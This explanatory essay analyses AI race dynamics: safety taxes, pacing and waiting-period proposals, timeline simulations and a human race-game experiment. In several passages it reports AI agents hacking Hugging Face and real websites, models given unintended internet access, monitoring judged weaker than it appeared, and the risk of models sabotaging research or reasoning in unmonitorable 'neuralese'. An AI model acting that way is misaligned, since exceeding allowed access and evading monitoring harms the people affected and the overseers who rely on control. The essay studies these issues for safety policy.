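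A larger lead helps mainly because a delay then reduces the developer's chance of winning by less. A two-month wait may decide a close race, but it matters much less to a company that is a year ahead. The table shows how much this moves the break-even point, still assuming that the careful developer's own risk falls from 10% to 5%.

| Chance of winning without the safeguard | Chance of winning with it | Rival risk above which the safeguard backfires |
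| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 50% | 48% | None |
| 70% | 60% | 40% |
| 70% | 65% | 75% |

From an even start, the safeguard is worth using if it loses the careful developer less than about 2.6 points, even against a rival that is certain to cause a disaster. The self-interested developer in the earlier example would also give up at most about 2.6 points for this safeguard. The two limits are the same because, against such a rival, the public is safe only if the careful developer wins safely.

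Some people in the AI safety community argue more generally that optional safeguards put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Cautious companies adopt the safeguards and slow down, while reckless companies carry on. The gap between them then grows, because better models attract more investment and are more useful for building their successors. If so, research that produces new safeguards could even help the most reckless company, unless governments make everyone use them. People who hold this view want more effort to go into policy, so that tests and fines slow every company.

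Anthropic has so far kept its position despite its caution. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposal, describes Anthropic as currently winning the race. Investors were not alarmed by the company's delayed training run either, since its shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Neither fact is strong evidence about longer delays. The safeguards Anthropic adopted before it took the lead may have caused little delay, and one morning's share price could reflect many things.

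Imitation would make a much bigger difference. Suppose the rival with a 40% risk copies the safeguard, which halves its risk to 20%, and the two developers are level again. The total risk is then 12.5%, compared with 25% if neither had adopted it. The careful developer's slowdown therefore reduces the expected risk if there is at least a 7.5% chance that the rival will follow. But the rivals that most need to copy a safeguard are probably the least likely to, so even a 7.5% chance may be optimistic for a company with a 40% risk.

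### When helping the careful developer backfires

If a lead makes a careful developer safer, a government or cloud computing provider might want to help it get ahead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model doing this by selling the developer computing power at a lower price. They find that a small advantage for the careful developer can make the race more dangerous.

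In the model, each developer divides the computing power it buys between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so a developer with three times its only rival's performance wins 75% of the time. A disaster hurts every developer. The odds against a developer causing one are

*s* = *AX*ᵅ / *p*ᶿ,

where *X* is the computing power it spends on safety and *p* is its performance. *A* is how productive safety spending is, and α is how fast safety improves as that spending grows. The size of the safety tax is θ: when it is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. Performance grows with computing power in a similar way, at a rate β.

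Suppose first that identical developers all get cheaper computing power. If each doubles both kinds of spending, this multiplies its safety odds by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and no safety tax (θ = 0), odds of 9 to 1 against a disaster improve to about 12.7 to 1, so the risk falls from 10% to 7.3%. With θ at 2, the odds worsen to about 6.4 to 1 and the risk rises to 13.6%. Cheaper computing makes the race safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if it is above. Jensen and colleagues find that this threshold stays the same when developers can also change how they split their spending.

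Suppose only one developer gets the subsidized price. If the subsidy is big enough, the others can barely compete, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety and the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%. This assumes that the favoured developer wants performance only in order to win. If it also profits from better performance in other ways, this may not hold. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety, because the favoured developer still has to race.

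Which developer gets the help also matters. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers that are identical except that one expects to lose more from a disaster. In many cases, subsidising the less careful one is safer. If the careful developer gets the subsidy, its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer's own safety spending may not make up for that. If the less careful developer gets it, it is under less pressure and spends more on safety. The careful one falls behind but won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

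This result depends on the safety tax, θ, and on who can cause a disaster. If every developer can cause one, whether or not it wins, helping the less careful developer is better when θ is low. When θ is higher, either choice can be better. Helping the careful developer then tends to be better if safety is cheap at first but improves slowly with spending, if performance starts low but improves quickly, or if computing power is expensive. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the pattern is much the same, except that helping the careful developer can also be better when θ is near zero.

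The answer changes again if "careful" means believing that safety is hard to achieve. When only the winner can cause a disaster and the careful developer's rival thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to help the careful developer. But when the careful developer is only somewhat more worried than its rival, helping the careful one often reduces safety.

Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of values, not by proving them. They also note that a developer that cared purely about safety would behave differently. Nobody knows θ for frontier models, so a government can't use the model to decide which company to support. Still, the model weakens the assumption that any lead for a careful company is good, because the team behind keeps racing and becomes more dangerous, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it gives up once the leader is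 far enough ahead for the safety level the leader has chosen.

### Whether staying in front speeds everyone up

A company that wants to lead has to keep building better models, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Amodei accepts this and says Anthropic has tried, imperfectly, to manage the tension for six years. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and draws others into both.

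In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment. It included deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and followed from the strategy, because the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces both the list and the reply.

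Whether a careful company should quit depends partly on who would replace it. In the earlier example, a careful developer uses the safeguard against a rival with a 40% risk, and the total risk is 26%. If the careful developer quit and a company as reckless as the rival took its place, the total would be 40%. Quitting would then reduce the risk only if the careful developer's presence had sped up the race enough to make every system over 50% more dangerous. But perhaps nobody would take its place. In Gan's model, where all labs are equally careful, a race between two labs is much safer than a race between three.

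A careful company could also stay in the race without trying to win it. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to push for first place. Anthropic has been less consistent. Calvin's list includes the company's comment, after the White House Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

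Leading by example also requires the leader to show others what it is doing, and some of that information could help them go faster. METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, ran into this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The redactions may have prevented this, but they also leave outsiders with less evidence to check and rivals with less to learn from.

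### Whether the leader is careful enough

The worked example assumes that the careful developer is safer than its rival. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models to be low in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. METR reviewed that judgement in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

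Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, but it made no redactions.

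If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, a less careful company with similar models may be nearly as safe today, and the leader's risk will rise as its models improve unless its safeguards improve too. That rise may come soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

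Anthropic has also failed to apply its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. Around 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which takes the figures from Anthropic's own risk report. Publishing such mistakes sets a good example for rivals, but the mistakes still count against the company's claim to be the careful one.

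Mowshowitz thinks even a perfectly executed version of Anthropic's approach would be "woefully inadequate", and that raising other companies to Anthropic's standard doesn't justify speeding up the race. His objection depends on how hard alignment is. A leader can show the others how it's done if good engineering and moderate caution are enough, but otherwise rivals that copy the leader will fail in the same way.

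Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed. In his September essay, Amodei argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States' lead over China is far shorter than that. If he is right, no American company, however careful, has enough of a lead to slow down for as long as safety requires. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, which would still mean using a lead to make time for safety, but the country's lead instead of a company's.

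*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Many safety researchers Benton knows feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will take over if their companies stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton would count holding AI progress at its present pace as a win, but he doubts this will happen while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing, which is partly why he left to join METR.

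In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further and asked safety-minded staff to resign. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all the access that employees have to information and resources. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with their employers' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects each company's claim that it must get there first because only it would use the technology morally. (Bengio also has a stake in where these people go next. He runs LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and his letter invites them to join efforts like it.)

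Amodei's recruiting mechanism depends on safety-minded people being willing to work for some frontier company. If large numbers of them left and refused to work for any, companies would lose a reason to compete on safety. But a credible threat to leave might make employers work harder to keep them.

### Whether rivals have copied

Anthropic's actions lend some support to the first step of the argument. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for safety. His examples include strict biological filters, a delay to its Mythos model, and support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Mowshowitz agrees that such choices were sacrifices, though he believes other considerations forced Anthropic to make them in several cases.

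There is much less evidence of imitation. In his recruiting story, Amodei names neither the companies nor the practices they adopted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives a longer list of the company's contributions. It describes several of its methods as now widely used, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, and Petri, a free tool for testing alignment. It adds that Clio, a system for studying how people use AI while protecting their privacy, has inspired similar work elsewhere. This is Anthropic's own account, and the list doesn't attribute any rival's decision to Anthropic's example. Techniques and free tools are also the easiest things to copy, since they may save a rival work.

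The spread of outside reviews of companies' risks is better documented. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers the risk that its models might sabotage its work, together with a review by METR. Four months later, METR began a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside frontier companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). This order fits the race to the top. But METR worked on both, so the practice may have spread because METR asked several companies to join, regardless of what Anthropic had done before.

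Government may have helped spread the use of embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September 2026, and Amodei says the White House Accord then called for similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's example could have influenced the Accord, but so could the alarm that summer after hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

Incidents like that can change several companies' behaviour at once, which is easy to mistake for imitation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a failure at OpenAI also prompted Anthropic to re-examine its old tests. Anthropic found that its models had been given unintended internet access 141,006 times,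 and that they had hacked real websites in three incidents.

Competitors have not always followed a more careful developer's example. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that his company xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. OpenAI stopped supporting export controls on AI technology while Anthropic kept supporting them. Anthropic itself dropped a commitment that would have been hard for competitors to copy, which was to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

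Karpf reports that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded favourably to Amodei's call for pacing. Their approval required no sacrifice, so Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would be a better test of whether rivals will follow, because they could match it only by giving up time. Anthropic announced it on 30 November 2026, too recently to tell whether any will.

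## How much time particular safeguards cost

A rival that copied Anthropic's 14-day wait could still sell its new model immediately, because the rule restricts only the model's use in research. But the rule applies to every model that advances the frontier, and when each model helps develop the next, small delays can add up to more than 14 days.

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has tried to calculate how much more. In December 2026 Lifland published estimates from the group's simulations for two milestones. The first is AI that can do all AI research as well as the best humans, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

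| Safeguard | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Each figure is the median of a wide range of simulated outcomes. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small, which he calls generous. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that the developer keeps it up until the milestones arrive. In the simulations, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

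### The model behind the estimates

*AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes an earlier version of the model, which divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. The forecast for this stage extends the trend METR measured in the length of software tasks AI can complete, then adjusts for changes in computing power and for the help AI already gives researchers.

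In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less because a company has limited computing power for experiments, but better taste gets more out of each one. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Good ideas become harder to find, but the AI also gets better at finding them. If the AI's ability grows faster than the difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. If the difficulty grows faster, progress dwindles until more computing power arrives.

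A waiting period slows this loop but does not stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new generation of models takes six months of work at today's speed and doubles the speed of research once researchers are allowed to use it. The first generation arrives after six months with or without a waiting period. The table shows when the later ones arrive, in months from the start.

| Wait before a new model may help with research | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation |
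| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Half a month | 9.25 | 11 | 12 |
| Two months | 10 | 12.5 | 14 |
| Nine months | 12 | 16.5 | 19.5 |

A two-month wait keeps researchers at the old speed for two months after the first generation arrives. They still finish a third of the work on the second generation in that time, so it arrives one month late instead of two. The wait repeats with each generation, and by the fourth the delays add up to 2.75 months, longer than a single wait.

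The simulations roughly follow this pattern. The delay grows from one milestone to the next, and a short wait causes more delay per day of waiting than a long one. Lifland's 14-day wait delays white-collar automation by about twice its length, while the 60-to-90-day wait delays it by somewhat less than twice. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model separately for a later milestone, superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the delays stay this short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

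Whether 126 days is a lot depends on what the time is for. Amodei hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei makes a more modest case for the 14-day version. He argues that it prevents the tightest form of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one, and gives human researchers more time to study the model first.

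The nine-month row in the table corresponds to an older and stricter idea. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that, for AI research, companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Besides slowing progress, this would delay when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage the research or align its successor with itself.

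### Why six weeks without pretraining delays so little

During a pretraining delay, researchers keep running experiments with help from the newest models, so the next training run starts late but with better methods than it would have had without the delay. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements an algorithmic overhang. It is one reason the proposal restricts the use of finished models, not training.

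In most of the AI Futures model's 2025 simulations, better methods contributed more to progress toward human-level AI than larger training runs did. In this model, a rule that slows the search for better methods therefore delays progress much more than one that postpones a large run. Lifland suspects that the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay.

The comparison is also uneven, because it sets a single delay against a rule that applies to every model for as long as takeoff lasts. If the half-month wait in the invented example applied only to the first generation, the delay would stay at about a week for every later generation.

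### How much the estimates depend on the model

The group's forecasts have moved by much more than any of these delays. In December 2025 its model predicted that AI would take over coding in about 2032. By November 2026 its forecasters expected AI to take over all of AI research, a later milestone, in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change mainly to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's help alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had given that less than a 4% chance.

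Keeping only the simulations that matched the new figure gave a median date of February 2027 for full automation of AI research. Simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. A waiting-period rule that begins in January 2027 has hardly any time to work if AI research is fully automated a month later.

One assumption about research taste can matter even more. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the model that splits taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold up at full scale, which researchers can check fairly quickly. The second is judging whether a better score means that an AI is more useful in the real world, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at the second skill as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes for taste in general, white-collar automation arrives in June 2027 in this variant. If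 it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date is February 2029. That 20-month difference is at least four times the delay Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day wait.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a quite different model, in which methods improve in proportion to the computing power available for experiments. If computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast. The paper acknowledges that the proportionality assumption is contestable because it rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. Taken literally, the model implies that a waiting period would cause no delay, because researchers would have just as much computing power during the wait.

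The AI Futures Project also considers computing power very important. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting companies to using 15% of their computing power for capability research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. A waiting period would delay it far less, and a cap would take effect immediately. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) examines a California bill that would impose both measures. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think the two complement each other, because a waiting period mainly slows development after AI has taken over research.

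The same analysis describes a loophole that could make the waiting period ineffective. The bill exempts models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power. Methods are improving so quickly that a new model just under the limit can probably outperform a larger one that is several months old. A company could therefore do its research with small new models and hardly slow down. The simulations assume there is no such loophole.

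### What the company loses

Amodei sees the six-week delay very differently from Lifland. In the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he calls it "very substantial" in a race where the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. (Chinese models, he adds, are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, so against them the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter.)

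Lifland and Amodei can both be right because they are measuring different things. Lifland asks when dangerous capabilities will exist, which depends mostly on research, and research continues. Amodei asks where Anthropic stands against its competitors, so it matters when the company has its next model.

Release timing is worth a lot of money. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that companies earn back much of a frontier model's enormous training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If a model would have had four months at the frontier before a rival overtook it, releasing it six weeks late shortens that period by about a third, assuming the rival keeps to its schedule.

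The pretraining delay may cost Anthropic a good deal of revenue while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. The 14-day wait delays those capabilities more, and the company can sell the model throughout. For a developer that wants the most safety with the least commercial damage, the wait looks much better, at least at first. Later it also weakens the company's competitive position, because its own research falls two to four weeks behind where it would have been.

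A company that slows down alone can also delay the field by no more than its lead over its closest rival. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of a rival that doesn't slow down. If safeguards delay the leader by four weeks, it still reaches a given capability first, and the field gets there four weeks later than it otherwise would have. If they delay it by five months, the rival gets there first, and the field is delayed by only three months.

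These calculations assume that the announced delay set Anthropic back by its full length. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. In that case, the company would lose much less than six weeks. Another commenter argues that the length of the delay understates the setback, because Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

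### Testing and readable reasoning

How much testing a model before use delays a company depends heavily on when the testing period starts and what work has to stop during it. In annawang's proposal, a company would file a digital fingerprint of a model with an auditor and then test the model for a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything else. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. Examples are problems that appear only when many copies work together or when a model has a long memory.

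Under this proposal, the company could test unfinished versions of the model while training continued. If the rule requires 30 days of testing and accepts tests on a version from 20 days before the end of training, the finished model waits only 10 more days. Saving this time is safe only if the two versions are similar, and annawang leaves open how similar they would have to be.

Another safeguard is to keep a model's reasoning in words that people can read. A model could instead reason in long strings of numbers, sometimes called neuralese, which might be more efficient but would be much harder to monitor. Larsen and Dean give avoiding neuralese as an example of a safeguard that slows progress by making a company use its resources less efficiently.

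They don't estimate the size of the efficiency loss. As an example of a large loss, *How to pace the US frontier* imagines companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. By Leike's measure, that is a performance tax of 900%, and he thought even 10% might be prohibitive. If computing power grows by 180% a year, as ronbodkin assumes in a model, a company would need about 2.2 years of growth to make up the difference. No developer could absorb that loss alone, so the proposal has companies adopt such algorithms together.

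Companies rarely publish what their own safeguards cost them, so outsiders mostly have to work with hypothetical figures like these. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish each purpose's share of computing power after an independent auditor has checked the figures. Readers could then see how much went to safety research or to the programs that screen for misuse, but not how much performance a company had lost by training its model more cautiously.

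### Safeguards that cost little or nothing

If a safeguard improves the product enough to make up for the time it takes, even a company in last place has reason to adopt it, so adoption doesn't depend on the leading company being careful. The clearest case is the training used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose outputs people preferred to those of a much larger model.

Guarding a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, takes money and staff time, but it also protects the company's lead, because anyone who stole the weights would gain that lead. The security work Anthropic planned for its six-week delay therefore protects some of the lead that the delay uses up.

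Publishing how a company divides its computing power shouldn't slow research much either, since the company can carry on as before. Larsen and Dean argue that it would let competitors trust a company's claim that it is pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether pacing holds can depend on that kind of visibility.

Even the proposed cap on capability research can raise a company's earnings in the short run, because it frees computing power to serve more customers if there is demand. In one example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 64% to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. However, the company's next models will be weaker than they would have been, and if only one company accepts the cap, its rivals' models will be better.

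A developer that slows down also loses less of its lead to a rival that copies its work. *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models whose answers they could train on and less advanced methods to steal. A rival that relied entirely on copying would stay just as far behind. One that did half of its own research and copied the rest would catch up somewhat, but by less than the length of the delay.

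Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and argues that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all relative to China. On this view, the country's real advantage is its computing power for AI, about nine times China's, rather than its lead of a few months in research. As AI improves, it does more of the research itself, so a country with more computing power to run it could regain lost ground quickly. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including export controls on chips no longer working and China pooling its computing power in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. The argument also doesn't apply to competition between American companies, which can buy the same chips.

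## Experiments in which people play the race

Formal models of the race assume that developers do whatever benefits them most, or copy whoever is doing best. Experiments can test how people behave when they must choose between speed and safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, matched them in pairs, and had each run a company in a race for technological supremacy. The game is a playable version of the SAFE/UNSAFE race that Han and colleagues had earlier analysed theoretically.

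### The game

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. A Safe move takes a player's company one step forward, and an Unsafe move takes it one and a half. An Unsafe move also earns more points immediately. It earns 2.4 if the rival plays Safe and 2 if the rival plays Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a Safe move. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players can't know in advance which round will be the last. The average race lasts nine rounds. The player who has gone further by the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If they are level, each gets 50.

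At the end of the race, the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that played Unsafe in half the rounds faces a 30% risk. The loser faces no such risk and keeps its earnings from the rounds.

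The table gives a player's average earnings, in points, if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so there is little dilemma. At 60% and 90%, both would do far better by playing Safe. But a player whose rival always plays Unsafe earns more by also playing Unsafe, even at 90%.

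A little Unsafe play is also very tempting. Suppose the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, the race lasts nine rounds, and the rival always plays Safe. One Unsafe move is enough to win by half a step and carries only a 10% risk of a setback. It would raise the player's average earnings from 59 points to about 99.

### The planned tests failed

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict Unsafe play. To measure that attitude before the race, they had each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

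Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people played Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions. When the maximum risk of losing everything is 90%, a winner who played Unsafe that often has about a 50% chance of losing everything. People's choice of gamble didn't predict Unsafe play either.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the version with a 10% maximum after seeing how people behaved in these two. In it, people played Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other two versions is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant after adjusting for players' backgrounds and the history of each race. The versions also ran on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. So it's hard to say how much of the difference, if any, is due to the risk.

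### Copying the rival

The results behind the paper's title come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after their planned ones had failed. Such results are useful, but they need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because researchers who look at many patterns will find some by chance.

The analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs, starting from the second round. They estimate how the odds of an Unsafe move depend on what has just happened. The clearest pattern is that people copied their rivals. In the most detailed version, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move is 0.61, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have played Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. (This is for a player who had just played Safe. For one who had just played Unsafe, the estimated multiplier is about 2.7.)

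The method the researchers had planned in advance gives a weaker effect. It allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play, and the multiplier drops to about 1.3, just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both people happened to like playing Unsafe. Copying early in the race may also have influenced a pair's general level of Unsafe play, in which case the planned method would understate the effect of copying.

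Players who answer an Unsafe move with another are also more likely to answer a Safe move with a Safe one, so copying can spread safety too. Amodei's race to the top and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing agreements both rely on this behaviour. But players in this game saw every move their rival made as soon as the round ended, which no AI company can do.

The odds of playing Unsafe later were 1.2 to 1.3 times as high for people who opened with an Unsafe move as for other players, though this result is only marginally significant in the more detailed versions of the analysis.

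### Falling behind

The evidence about race position is less solid than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's opening move. For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect is the opposite, with a lead slightly raising the odds of another Unsafe move. In simpler analyses that average over these situations, people who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more, if anything.

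Players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who like playing Unsafe. This could hide any tendency for being ahead to make players more cautious. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates don't isolate causes. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start would be a much better test.

A player who is behind also has a financial reason to play Unsafe. Losers never suffer a setback, so someone with little hope of catching up can earn 1.4 extra points a round by playing Unsafe, at little risk. Fear of falling behind may well have contributed, but players without that fear would have had the same financial reason.

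### The model fitted afterwards

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model to explain what they had seen. It works like Han and colleagues' simulation and keeps its three strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and the conditional one, here called Conditionally Safe. It adds a fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which also copies the rival's last move but opens with Unsafe instead of Safe.

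Always Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always playing Safe never lasts, because a rival can beat it with a single Unsafe move. Conditionally Safe does best at 90% because, against an Unsafe rival, it loses half a step in the first round and then matches the rival's speed, so it finishes second and escapes the setback. In a nine-round race, this earns it 16.6 points, while two players who were always Unsafe would average 6.8.

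The model matches the experiment only if its players pay little attention to what they earn. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the model's standard settings, Unsafe play would be 99%, 98% and 2% in the three versions, which is far from what people did. In the version of the model that fits best, a player who meets someone earning 50 points more copies them about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model shows that conditional strategies could produce the observed pattern, but it does not independently test whether they did, because its designers chose both the strategies and the amount of noise after seeing the data.

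### What the game leaves out

Every pair competed under the same rules, and nobody played without a rival. So the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. People playing alone for the same money might have taken many of the same risks.

The risk of a setback also fell only on the winner, whereas a serious AI accident could hurt rivals and the public. It isn't obvious how sharing the risk would change people's behaviour. Some might take more care if the rival could also lose everything, but others might decide, like Dziuda's firms, that they may as well race.

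Playing Safe in this game is a safety measure that slows development, because it reduces a player's speed by a third. Unlike most real safety measures, it removes all risk for a player who never chooses Unsafe. Players could also see their exact risk on the screen, whereas no developer can see theirs.

The players were also unlike AI executives. Their average age was 28, and they were playing a 20-minute game for a £2 prize. A chief executive answers to a board and investors, has a reputation to protect, and can talk to rivals and regulators. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding some of these conditions to later experiments, for example by letting players make binding commitments, monitor each other or agree to slow down together. Those versions would be more informative about the policies now under discussion than the original game.

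### Laboratory contests

Economists have long studied how people take risks in contests. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's summary of this research, people often take more risk when doing so improves their standing, when they are unlikely to win, and when the winner gets a larger share of the reward.

A player's position in the race can determine whether they gamble, whatever their attitude to risk. In an invented example, two players have one move left, and one is two points behind. A safe move gains one point for certain, while a gamble has a 30% chance of gaining three points and otherwise gains nothing. If the leader makes the safe move, the player behind needs more than three points to win, so even a successful gamble would not be enough. If the leader has already finished, the gamble wins 30% of the time and the safe move never does. Even a very cautious player would then gamble,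 while a reckless player in the lead would have no reason to.

Both the contests and the race game show that someone's place in a competition can matter more than their taste for risk. If the same is true of companies, appointing cautious leaders won't be enough to make the companies cautious. A developer that falls behind because of a slow safeguard also has more reason to drop it.

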